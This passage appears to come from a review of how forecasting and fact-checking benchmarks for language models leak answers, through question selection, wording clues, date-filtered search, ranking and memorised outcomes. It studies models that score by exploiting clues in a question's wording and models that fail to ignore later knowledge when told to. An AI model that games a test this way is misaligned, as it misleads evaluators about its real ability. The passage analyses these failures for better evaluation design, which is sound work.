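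Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. Let q be the probability of "yes" given what people knew at the earlier date. Let a be the chance that the question ends up in the test if the answer turns out to be "yes", and b the chance if it turns out to be "no". For a question that is in the test, the probability of "yes" is then

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

If a and b are equal, this is q, and the choice of question reveals nothing about the answer. For the Queen in 2025, a is 0, so the probability is 0 whatever q was. For "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", the probability is 1, because until 2036 testers can grade the question only if the answer is "yes", which makes b 0.

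The Sudan question is from a dataset that Danny Halawi and colleagues published in 2024. Paleka and colleagues audited this dataset and three others, and presented the audit in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's dataset had resolved early and required no forecasting. In PROPHET, a 2025 dataset of questions that had resolved by August 2024, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason.

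A model can benefit from such a question only if it realises that someone has already graded the question, or learns the pattern from similar ones. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that fixing these flaws would lower any published result.

### Questions written from news reports

Forecasting websites supply too few good questions, so some researchers have language models write them from news articles. For example, a model reads an article from November and writes a question that someone could have asked in October. But news is mostly about things that happened. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a newspaper may report that schools in Nevada are closing this week but is much less likely to report that schools in Washington are staying open.

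Suppose a school district has a 5% chance of closing its schools in a given week. If it closes them, a question about the closure has an 80% chance of entering the test. If it doesn't, the chance is 1%. By the formula above, the probability of "yes" for a question in the test is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0095), or 81%. A model that accounts for how the testers made the questions should answer 81%. A good forecaster that doesn't will answer 5% and get a Brier score of 0.90 whenever the schools closed. The bias can therefore lower the scores of good forecasters as well as reward guessing.

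News coverage also leaves out things that no longer exist. Suppose a company shuts down in early 2025. A year earlier, someone could sensibly have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. Few articles mention the company afterward, so a model that generates questions from late 2025 news is unlikely to generate one about it. Most of the company questions will be about survivors, and a forecaster who ignores the risk of failure will do better on them than on questions that also cover companies that failed. Studies of investment funds have the same problem, known as survivorship bias, when they leave out funds that have closed.

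Even an open-ended question can reveal that something happened. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on questions written from Al Jazeera articles, such as "Who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister?" The wording implies that someone will be sworn in. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, often gave answers such as "no new appointment", which lowered its score. Such an answer can be a sensible forecast before the event, but it will rarely be correct when every question comes from an article that contains its answer.

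### Daily Oracle

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, introduced Daily Oracle, a dynamic benchmark that adds questions from the news every day. Their analysis covers 31,510 questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024. They produce the questions in four steps:

1. They select six articles per day, three at random and three on the most heavily covered topics.
2. A language model summarises what is new in each article. A stronger model then writes two yes-or-no questions, one with each answer, and two multiple-choice questions.
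3. The stronger model adds three wrong options to each multiple-choice question.
4. The weaker model gives each question 0 to 2 points on each of seven criteria, and the researchers keep those with at least 13 of the 14 points. Two of the criteria are that nobody could have answered the question before the article appeared and that the wording does not reveal later information.

Dai and colleagues tested eight models without search. Between the start and end of the period, their average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on yes-or-no questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions. When given the source article, most models scored around 90%, so most of the questions have a clear answer.

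The researchers acknowledge that news articles leave out events that never occurred, but defend their method by pointing to flaws in questions from forecasting websites. In a random sample of 50 such questions, only 28% were well defined, and both the number of questions and the mix of topics changed greatly over the years. This is a good argument for a benchmark meant to track changes over time, but a weaker one for a benchmark meant to measure how well a model forecasts, because a clue that works equally well every year raises all the scores without creating a trend.

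Four people checked 60 of the questions against the seven criteria. They agreed barely more than chance would predict on whether a question was unanswerable before the article appeared (0.02, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This measure can be low because nearly every question gets the same rating, so it does not show that the filter fails. But at least one question in the benchmark clearly breaks the rule, because it asks how many US states the April 2024 solar eclipse would cross, which astronomers had worked out long before.

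Paleka and colleagues object more to questions that nobody would have thought to ask. One is whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Another is whether an apple juice recall would grow to 133,500 cases. They estimate that over 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, but call this judgement "inherently subjective".

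### What a classifier can learn from the questions alone

A question-only baseline is a more objective test. The tester trains a simple model on questions and their answers, without any evidence about the events, then tests it on later questions. If it does well, the wording probably contains clues. Paleka and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, too old to have seen the outcomes. They balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always giving the same answer would be right half the time.

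| Source of questions | Format | Accuracy from guessing | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle | yes or no | 50% | over 80% |
| Daily Oracle | four options | 25% | up to 80% |
| Daily Oracle's method with a newer model and better prompts | four options | 25% | 55% |
| Manifold Markets | yes or no | 50% | 59% |
| Metaculus, another forecasting website | yes or no | 50% | 55% |

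Some of this accuracy may be legitimate, because a classifier can learn real regularities, such as that committees usually approve the bills they vote on. People wrote the Manifold and Metaculus questions before the outcomes, so accuracy on those questions shows roughly how much such regularities can help, and accuracy on Daily Oracle is far higher.

The wording of its questions may help a model guess the answer. One asks whether the key prosecution witness in Donald Trump's New York hush money trial would be "someone other than Michael Cohen", and the answer is "no". The question writer needed a "no" question for each article, and an easy way to produce one is to take a fact and add "other than". In multiple-choice questions, the options may also give clues. Dai and colleagues themselves suggest that the wrong options, which a language model made up, may be less plausible than the right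 one.

The classifier also did better than the much stronger models that Dai and colleagues tested. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly answered 64% of the yes-or-no questions and 62% of the multiple-choice questions from 2024. The classifier had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own questions, so its accuracy shows that a model could learn to exploit the clues, but not that the models in the original study did.

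This makes the clues a greater concern for systems trained to forecast. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a language model write training questions from about 248,000 news articles. They told it not to reveal the answers, but over 40% of the questions selected for the dataset still contained the answer. A second model removed about 90% of these cases by rewriting or rejecting questions, and a text search removed the rest.

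To test this repair, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 30,000 unrepaired questions. It became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. After training on 30,000 repaired questions, it improved. This is good evidence that removing the most obvious clues helps, but rewriting a question does not change which events make the news.

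### Waiting, balancing and dating

To prevent cases like the Queen's, Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which testers could by now have confirmed every possible answer. Testers therefore have to wait until a question's deadline has passed, even if the question is settled earlier. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* includes the question "Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?", asked as if on 1 July. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but under this rule testers would leave the question out until 1 October, because before then they could not have confirmed a "no".

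Paleka and colleagues don't measure how this rule changes scores, but it removes this form of leakage because timing no longer favours one answer. The rule also leaves fewer questions, especially long-range ones, since a question about 2036 can't be used until 2036.

Adding questions with the opposite answer is much less effective. Daily Oracle already does this, and the classifier still exceeded 80% on a balanced set. Balancing prevents a model from doing well by always answering "yes", but it does not remove clues in the wording. Paleka and colleagues used a similar method in an earlier dataset of theirs and call it an incomplete fix, because the added questions are as oddly specific as the originals.

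To avoid news questions that could be answered too early, Goel and colleagues had models with web search find the earliest date on which someone could have inferred each answer, and used that as the resolution date. One question asked which country a regional health body would review alongside the United States at a meeting on measles in April 2026. The body named Mexico in January, but a model put the earliest date at 11 November 2025, when Canada had just lost its measles-free status and only the United States and Mexico were close to losing theirs. The researchers discarded the question because their test period began in January.

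They also removed questions that models could answer confidently from sources up to June 2025, and those that models got wrong even with full web access. They kept 330 questions from more than 10,000 articles. The filtering probably removed many giveaways, but also questions about events that were predictable for good reasons. The best agent's accuracy of 25% therefore doesn't estimate how well it would predict the news in general.

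### Replaying questions from prediction markets

Testers can avoid artificial wording by using questions that people asked before the event. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, took yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and let models read only Reddit posts from before a chosen date. The people who wrote these questions did not know the outcomes, but the researchers who chose among them did.

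Of 3,427 markets that resolved to "yes" or "no", 83% resolved to "no". The researchers selected 216 with nearly equal numbers of each outcome, so that a model could not do well by always answering "no". This balancing also penalises a forecaster for knowing how rarely such events happen. A forecaster who answered 17% to every question, close to the true rate of "yes", would have a Brier score of 0.14 on all the markets but 0.35 on the balanced set, which is worse than always answering 50%.

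The other selection rule is a bigger problem. The researchers had a language model search Reddit for evidence on both sides of each market, and they kept only markets with strong evidence for the side that won. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* criticises this rule for favouring questions that the archive already answers. If Reddit users mostly expected the wrong outcome, the market was likely to be excluded. A model that adopts the majority view on Reddit will therefore score better on this set than it would on new markets.

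Access to Reddit improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models that Ye, Dineen and colleagues tested. Qwen3-32B had the best result, improving from 0.234 to 0.179. Part of this gain probably comes from how the markets were selected, and running the same models on a random sample of the 3,427 markets would show how much. Without Reddit, only three of the nine models scored better than 0.25, so these fairly small models evidently got little help from the questions alone.

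The choice of questions can also put human forecasters at a disadvantage in a comparison. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed Polymarket events if traders were already nearly certain of the outcome that then occurred. An event with an outcome that traders gave a 99% chance was dropped if they were right but could stay if they were wrong. This makes the traders look less accurate than they were. All 12 models still scored worse than the market, and restoring the removed events would not put any of them ahead, because the market's forecasts for those events were almost perfect.

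Market questions have a separate weakness, which is that a model may find the traders' forecasts and copy them.

### Choosing questions without looking at the outcomes

Testers can also choose questions by a rule that uses only earlier information. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* describes using a program for most of its 287 questions. The program takes a past date and looks for events that were still pending then. Some come from published calendars of company earnings, central bank decisions and official statistics. A fixed formula sets the threshold for these, so neither the topic nor the threshold depends on what happened. For example, one question is whether UK economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%, the first published figure for the previous quarter.

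The first release does not fully follow this method, since its creators acknowledge that some questions were written with the outcomes visible. Even so, eight recent models without search had Brier scores between about 0.20 and 0.25. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was only modestly better than always answering 50%, and some of that advantage may be real forecasting skill. But these models had not trained on the benchmark's questions, so a classifier like the one Paleka and colleagues used would be a stricter test.

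A live test removes the need for such precautions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses only questions whose answers are unknown when forecasters submit their predictions, so nobody can select or word the questions with the outcome in mind.

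## Can a system with web search be kept from finding the answer?

Choosing questions carefully is not enough if the system can look up the outcomes by searching the web as it is on the day of the test. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 for the highest price of Apple shares on 23 January 2026, about five months after its training cutoff. With unrestricted search, it gave the correct price, $249.41, in all three runs. When the researchers screened out later information, it answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40. Across 61 questions, screening lowered the five models' scores from 48–69 out of 100 to 23–35.

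The questions were new to the models, but the systems could search the web for the answers. In a backtest, testers therefore need to limit the search to what a forecaster could have read at the time. The easiest way is to use a search engine's date filter, such as Google's "before:" operator.

### An audit of two date filters

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well these filters work on 393 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2021 and 2025:

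1. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question.
2. The researchers ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo, limited to pages from before the question opened, and downloaded about 100 pages per question. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 questions.
3. The model gpt-oss-120b read each page together with the question and its answer, and scored any later information from 0 to 4.

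The examples in the table use the question of whether countries X and Y will both ratify a treaty by 2024. The last two columns give the share of questions for which at least one page received that score or higher.

| Score | Later information on the page | Example | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or irrelevant | A 2024 copyright notice | – | – |
| 1 | On the topic but no help | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group | 98.5% | 98.2% |
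| 2 | A weak hint | X joined a related initiative | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | A major clue, or part of the answer | X's parliament introduced a ratification bill | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer | The official registry shows that Y is not eligible | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all the pages contained information from after the cutoff. The share was higher for older questions, because their pages had more time to change. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

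To check the model's scoring, two people scored 134 pages. Of the 23 pages that the model gave the top score of 4, the people gave 18 a 4 and five a 3. The 41% and 55% may therefore be slightly too high, but nearly all of those questions probably had at least a major leak. The 71% and 81% are less certain because the model gave a 3 to seven of the 87 pages that the people scored 2 or lower. With about 100 pages per question, one such mistake is enough to misclassify a question.

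### How later information gets past the filter

El Lahib and colleagues identified four ways a search can reveal what happened after a question opened. One is that website owners often update a page without changing its original date. For a question opened in November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024, Google returned a database of missile tests first published in 2017, to which its maintainers had added launches up to 2023.

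An unchanged article can also appear next to new headlines. For the same question, Google returned a 2016 article that contained nothing about later events, but the page's list of related articles mentioned a December 2023 missile launch.

Some pages have the wrong date. For a question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, one page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. Testers who check each page's date as a second safeguard would still let this page through.

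A page can also reveal an outcome by what it leaves out. One question from 2021 was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that listed no war, so a model could infer that the answer was "no". The researchers never scored an omission above 3, because a timeline may be incomplete.

These problems also occur with a third search engine, Brave. Goel and colleagues tried it while building FutureSim, their test of forecasting agents on news from early 2026. On the simulated date of 30 January, an agent searched for favourites in the women's downhill race at the Winter Olympics. Brave returned a fan wiki page dated 9 January that already listed the medallists from the race on 8 February.

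Databases can leak in a similar way. Paleka and colleagues mention the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer contain the original figures, so a backtest set in 2000 could use numbers that no investor had at the time.

### How much the leaks improve forecasts

To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues took 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, which is after gpt-oss-120b's training cutoff. Google had returned at least one page containing the answer for every one of them. The model then forecast each question with different sets of pages:

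| Pages supplied | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Score 0 (no later information) | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

Without leaks, the model was hardly better than always answering 50%. With pages that strongly leaked the answer, its typical forecast gave the correct outcome a probability of about 88%. Its mean error with these pages was much higher than its median error because it was still badly wrong on a few questions.

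This shows that a model will use leaked answers when it has them, but it doesn't show how much date-filtered search inflates an ordinary backtest. The researchers chose the questions because an answer had leaked, which was not the case for most questions in the Google audit. They also supplied either clean pages or leaking ones, while a real search returns a mixture. If about 2.6 of 100 pages contain the answer, a system that reads ten at random has about a 23% chance of finding it. The real chance may be higher, because pages that answer the question are likely to rank well.

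The same model judged the pages and made the forecasts. If it wrongly judged that a page supported the correct answer, it would probably misread the page the same way when forecasting, which would make the leak seem more useful than it was. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using different models for the two jobs.

*OracleProto* describes a more realistic comparison. Four models answered 300 questions without search, with date-filtered search, and with date-filtered search after another model had removed results that mentioned anything later than the cutoff. Both kinds of search used the same saved results. Scores were 41 to 45 out of 100 without search, 72 to 73 with the date filter alone, and 56 to 61 when the results were also screened.

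Removing the screening therefore raised scores by 13 to 16 points, more than the 11 points between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main benchmark. Some of that increase is legitimate, because the screening also removed announcements of future events and speculation about them, which a forecaster could have read at the time. But two backtests can give very different scores just because one screened its search results and the other didn't.

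### Old pages in a present-day order

Even if all the pages in the results are old and unchanged, their order can reflect later events. A search engine ranks pages from 2018 with its current algorithm, so pages that became important later may appear higher than they did in 2018.

Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan", the name of a very large Chinese city, with results limited to before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned pages about US politics, including an explanation of the Electoral College. That date had no strong link to politics until a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

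These examples are only suggestive, because outsiders can't rerun the old rankings for comparison. Paleka and colleagues don't estimate how much the bias affects forecasts. But screening individual pages can't remove it, because each page is harmless by itself. The researchers suggest ranking pages with a simple formula based on words shared with the query, or with a model trained before the forecast date, though they acknowledge that this may make search results much worse.

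### Pages saved before the outcome

A page saved on 1 June cannot contain news from 2 June. In 2025, the company FutureSearch relied on this for Bench to the Future, a backtest with a collection of web pages saved before each question resolved. When an agent searches, the benchmark sends the query to Google and returns only pages from the collection. El Lahib and colleagues point out that Google's current ranking still determines the order of those pages, which FutureSearch acknowledges as a possible source of bias.

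The creators also have to save the pages while each question is still open. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* notes that testers must therefore plan each new set of questions in advance.

Using an archive that other people already maintain avoids the need to plan ahead. FutureSim uses 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources, published between January 2023 and March 2026. They come from Common Crawl's news archive, which stores articles with the date each was copied. About 7.12 million are available on the first simulated day, and more are added as the simulation advances.

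Goel and colleagues built their own search tool for these articles. It ranks them partly by shared words and partly by similarity of meaning, using a model that finished training in mid-2025. Events in the test period, January to March 2026, therefore could not have influenced that model. The agents can also run commands, so the researchers cut off their internet access and hid the folders containing later articles.

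The main drawback of this approach is that a news archive lacks many company, government and specialist websites. For background information, testers can add Wikipedia, which keeps every earlier version of its articles. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has old copies of many other pages. El Lahib and colleagues mention it as a possible remedy but did not test it.

### Screening pages from the live web

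Testers who want wider coverage can let the system search the live web and have another model remove pages containing information from after the cutoff. In *OracleProto*, the forecasting model writes the query, and the test software adds the date limit so that the model cannot change it. A screening model then receives each result's text and date, but not the question or the answer. It removes any result that mentions an event, plan or speculation about a time after the cutoff, as well as uncertain cases.

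In the comparison with four models, this rule removed between 57% and 60% of the results. Some removals were clearly mistakes. For example, the screening model rejected a page from September 2025 as too recent for a question with a cutoff in April 2026.

To find remaining leaks, the researchers had GPT 6.1 Sol check 10,000 of the retained results from the main benchmark. It flagged 137 (1.37%) for stating facts from after the cutoff. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results it had passed. Because they checked only 1,000 of those, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1.7%.

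The share of forecasts affected is larger, because a model reads several results for each forecast. In the four-model comparison, about seven results per attempt passed screening. If leaks are spread evenly, roughly 9% of attempts would include at least one. Many of these leaks would be harmless, since the audit counted any later fact, whether or not it helped answer the question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports a similar rate of about 1.5% for its own system, but according to *OracleProto*, only language models checked those results.

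Screening by date also fails if the answer was public before the recorded date, as with *OracleProto*'s question about a race in Monaco. One configuration of GPT-5.3 Codex found a race report from the last permitted day and correctly named the top three drivers in all three attempts. Another configuration didn't search and was wrong every time.

FABench, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, combines an archive with screened search. It reserves half of each list of results for the archive, which holds about 20.1 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, all from before the forecast date of 1 July 2026. The other half is for live pages approved by a model that has no access to the question or answer. The model removes items such as advertisements and lists of related articles, then withholds the whole page if any information from after the forecast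 date remains. It allows plans and predictions that were public before that date.

When the agents used only live search, the reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages, a much smaller share than in *OracleProto*. The same model then reviewed 3,087 pages again at a higher reasoning effort, and 95.7% of its decisions stayed the same. This measures consistency more than accuracy, because the model could make the same mistake twice. The reviews cost about $1,200 in total.

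Comparing the two halves of FABench gives better evidence that its screening works. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score was about 0.209 without search, 0.180 with only the archive and 0.174 with only screened live search. The results for the other seven models were similarly close. If answers often got past the reviewer, models should have scored much better with live search than with the archive, which can't contain the answers.

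The evidence is weaker for individual subjects. Adding live search to the archive helped most with questions about technology, health and culture. The benchmark's creators suggest that the useful information was on company and regulator websites, which a news archive often lacks. This explanation is plausible, but leaked answers would produce the same pattern.

### Should the screening model know the answer?

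Chai and colleagues gave their screening models the question, the correct answer and the cutoff. A model given the answer can detect it on a page with no date or a false date. To test the method, they labelled 150 sets of search results and 150 full pages without knowing the models' classifications. The screening missed two of the 26 leaking sets of results and none of the 41 leaking pages.

In one of the misses, the question was which film would lead the US box office chart on 19 March 2026. A search result dated April 2019 contained the headline of a box office report for 13–15 March 2026, which began with *Hoppers*, the correct answer. The screening model did not notice the later date or connect the weekend's results with the following week's chart.

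A screening model with access to the answer can also remove legitimate evidence because the evidence turned out to be right. One question asked whether *Bugonia* would receive an Oscar nomination for best picture. Two days before the announcement, *Variety* predicted that it would, and the screening model blocked the article for implying the answer. There would have been less reason to block a prediction that the film would miss out, so this kind of screening could leave a forecaster with too many wrong predictions. Of the 55 full pages that the model blocked, 14 were safe.

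Chai and colleagues argue that it is safer to block too much than too little, because an agent can usually find the same information elsewhere. In the *Bugonia* case, the agent found similar predictions in other publications. This argument is reasonable for a widely covered event, but an obscure question may have only one useful source.

Screening can also make forecasters look better than they are, even if the screening model doesn't know the answer. Paleka and colleagues describe an article that pointed to the wrong outcome until its publisher updated it. The screening removes the updated article, so the forecaster never reads the misleading version that was online at the time.

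To support their method, Chai and colleagues compared its scores with live scores from one week in May 2026 and found a correlation of 0.92. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 11 data points come from only five forecasting methods and the correlation would be just as high if leaks raised every score by the same amount.

| Method | What it blocks | What can still get through | Main cost |
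|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine's date filter | Pages that the search engine dates after the cutoff | Updated pages, new headlines beside old articles, wrongly dated pages, present-day ranking | Almost none |
| Pages saved for each question (Bench to the Future) | All text written after the page was saved | Present-day ranking | Testers must save the pages before the outcome |
| Dated news archive with its own search (FutureSim) | Later text and present-day ranking | Answers published before the recorded date | Little beyond news, and testers must run a search system |
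| Live search, screened without the answer (*OracleProto*, half of FABench) | Most pages with later information | Some later facts, present-day ranking | Lost evidence and a fee for every review |
| Live search, screened with the answer (Agentic Time Machine) | Most pages with later information, and undated pages that state the answer | Some answers in search results, present-day ranking | Which evidence remains depends on the outcome |

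For most backtests, a dated archive with its own search tool is the safest choice. Screened live search is worth the extra risk if the questions depend on sources outside the news, especially if testers also report scores with the archive alone.

### When the fact-check is already online

Tests of fact-checking systems leak the answer more directly, because the system may find the professional fact-check and copy its verdict. Blocking fact-checkers' websites does not solve this, because news sites report the verdicts and social media users post them in reply to the original claim.

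Testers can instead limit the search to pages that predate the claim, since the fact-check comes later. El Lahib and colleagues report that AVeriTeC and DEFAME, a 2025 system that checks claims in text and images, both restrict evidence by date. They warn that any test relying on search engines' date filters may have the same leaks as forecasting backtests, although they audited only forecasting questions.

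A date filter probably catches most of the original fact-checks, which usually have a clear publication date. It is less likely to catch an old article about energy drinks that now appears beside the headline "No, the ministry has not banned energy drinks for children". The risk is probably greater for older claims, just as it was for older questions in the audit. The 491 AVeriTeC claims that He and colleagues used are all from October 2020 or earlier, so website owners have had at least six years to update the relevant pages.

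A strict date limit can also remove evidence a system needs. Suppose the claim about energy drinks appears on Monday, the ministry denies it on Tuesday, and a fact-checker quotes the denial on Thursday. A Monday limit excludes both the fact-checker's verdict and the denial, which is the best evidence. A Wednesday limit allows the denial, but also any other fact-check published on Tuesday.

A date limit also doesn't exclude earlier fact-checks of a claim that has resurfaced. If fact-checkers debunked a rumour in 2022 and it returns in 2026, their article predates the new version and passes the filter. A newsroom would want its system to find that article, but testers who want to know whether the system can reach a verdict from original sources would have to screen the pages' content as well. They could give a screening model the claim without the verdict and have it remove any page that judges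 whether the claim is true.

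## What does a fall in scores after the cutoff show?

Many researchers look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff. They usually take a fall as a sign that the model remembered some of the earlier answers, and level scores as a sign that it did not. For example, GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that the contest website CodeForces had added before 5 September 2021, but did far worse on later ones. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites this as strong evidence of memorisation.

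However, old and new items can differ in other ways. Suppose remembered answers add M points to a model's score on the earlier items. Suppose also that the later items are harder, which costs D points, and that the model's background knowledge is out of date for the later period, which costs B points. The total fall is

M + D + B

If the score falls by 6 points, M could be 6 or 0. D can also be negative. If M is 5 but the later items are easier by 5 points, the score stays level even though the model remembered many answers. Researchers cannot separate these causes using scores alone, so they need other evidence about difficulty and background knowledge. They need the same evidence to interpret the rise in fact-checking error that Rothermel and colleagues found after models' cutoffs.

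### Telling models to ignore what they know

The best evidence for the usual reading comes from *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. Li and colleagues asked whether testers could backtest a model on events from before its cutoff by telling it to ignore later knowledge. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 resolved before the earliest model cutoff (April 2024) and 276 after the latest (January 2025). The models answered with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

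Without the instruction, the models' average Brier score was about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, which is hardly better than always answering 50%. The instruction closed only 48% of this gap. It worked best for business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst for politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events, such as elections, are harder for a model to ignore.

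Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the gap, even though more than 98% of the reasoning they wrote under the instruction contained no reference to later events. The gap was larger for models trained specifically to reason (0.097) than for the others (0.067), although the reasoning models' explanations appeared to contain slightly fewer such references.

Some leaks were obvious. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance and cited parliamentary votes from after the simulated date. It is harder to judge Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, which it justified by saying that wars rarely end so quickly. The answer may have drawn on training data about the outcome, but a good forecaster could have given it without knowing what happened. When the reasoning shows no leak,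 accurate forecasts suggest one only if the earlier questions were no easier than the later ones.

Li and colleagues therefore looked at forecasts people had made on Metaculus in the first two weeks after each question opened. The human forecasters' Brier scores were 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so the later questions were probably not much harder.

That comparison does not account for the effect of the instruction itself. A model that truly reasoned as if it were January 2023 would be forecasting at most about 16 months ahead on the earlier questions, but at least two years ahead on the later ones. The longer horizon might lower its scores on the later questions, so some of the remaining 52% of the gap may not come from remembered outcomes.

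### The same questions on either side of two cutoffs

Another way to rule out differences in difficulty is to give the same questions to models with different cutoffs. Li and colleagues did this with questions from the last quarter of 2024. These fall after GPT-5.1's cutoff (September 2024) but before DeepSeek-V3.2's, which the paper gives as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another.

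| Questions | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 0.136 | 0.204 |
| After both cutoffs | 0.23 | 0.21 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was better than the other model by 0.068 when it could have known the outcomes and worse by 0.02 when neither model could. Its advantage fell by about 0.09. Both models answered the same questions, so harder questions can't explain the fall. A general difference in forecasting skill can't explain it either.

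However, the result comes from only one pair of models. DeepSeek-V3.2 had also trained on more news from autumn 2024, which would help it forecast events even if it did not know the outcomes. Each model's score worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but this evidence comes from the same pair. The study included seven other models with cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025, and comparing more pairs would have made the finding much firmer.

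### Checking for leaks directly

Testers can avoid comparing old and new questions by asking for facts that nobody could have predicted. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) told models to answer as if from a date before an unexpected event, such as a disaster, and asked when it happened. They counted only events whose dates the model gave correctly without that restriction. Even when told not to use later information, GPT-4o gave the exact date for 38% of events when the simulated date was a week before the event, and for 3.5% when it was a year before.

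Newer models still do this. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports average rates of 22% for GPT-5.4, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the simulated date was one day before the event, all three models gave the correct date for nearly half the questions. Some of those answers may be guesses, since the next day is an obvious choice if the question implies that something is about to happen.

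A model that does not give a date can still use its knowledge in a forecast. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) therefore split the reasoning behind forecasts into claims, looked up when each claim first became public, and weighted each by how much it affected the forecast. When three models forecast without search, information from after the simulated date made up 5.2%, 2.7% and 1.0% of their weighted reasoning on questions from before their cutoffs, and 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.2% on questions from after their cutoffs.

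The low figures on later questions show that the method rarely produces false positives. But it can detect only what a model writes down, so the true effect of remembered outcomes may be larger.

### Two kinds of question from the same papers

A fall in scores can have several causes, and scores that stay level can also mislead. For *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted to arXiv, a public research archive, between May 2023 and June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from 1,098 of these papers into 1,643 questions, each with one correct answer that takes at least five steps to reach. They then gave the questions to eight models with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025.

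On average, accuracy was 2.19 percentage points higher after the cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 3.78. It fell in only two of the 16 combinations of model and subject, both in mathematics.

The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 results as independent even though the models answered the same questions. If the later physics questions happened to be easier, all eight models would have improved together. All eight did improve in physics, by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 0.8 in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent papers may have produced easier questions.

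They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the papers by removing five important terms from each. The table shows how accuracy changed after the cutoff, in percentage points, for the three models that answered both kinds of question.

| Model | Written by o4-mini, mathematics | Written by o4-mini, physics | Fill-in-the-blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +1.6 | +3.7 | −0.7 |
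| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.5 | +5.1 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +4.1 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

The falls in the last column are small. With 2,000 blanks split evenly between the two periods, chance alone would often produce a difference of 2 points. The evidence is somewhat better for abstracts from RealMath, an earlier benchmark also based on mathematics papers. Three other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on abstracts from after their cutoffs.

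Level scores do not prove that the source material was missing from the training data, since these results show that questions from the same papers can produce either level or falling scores. This matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the scores are inflated. A model may have read a paper and still gain little from it on a difficult question about one of its theorems. Level scores then correctly indicate that memory did not help much, as long as the later questions were not easier.

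### Tracing answers back to the training data

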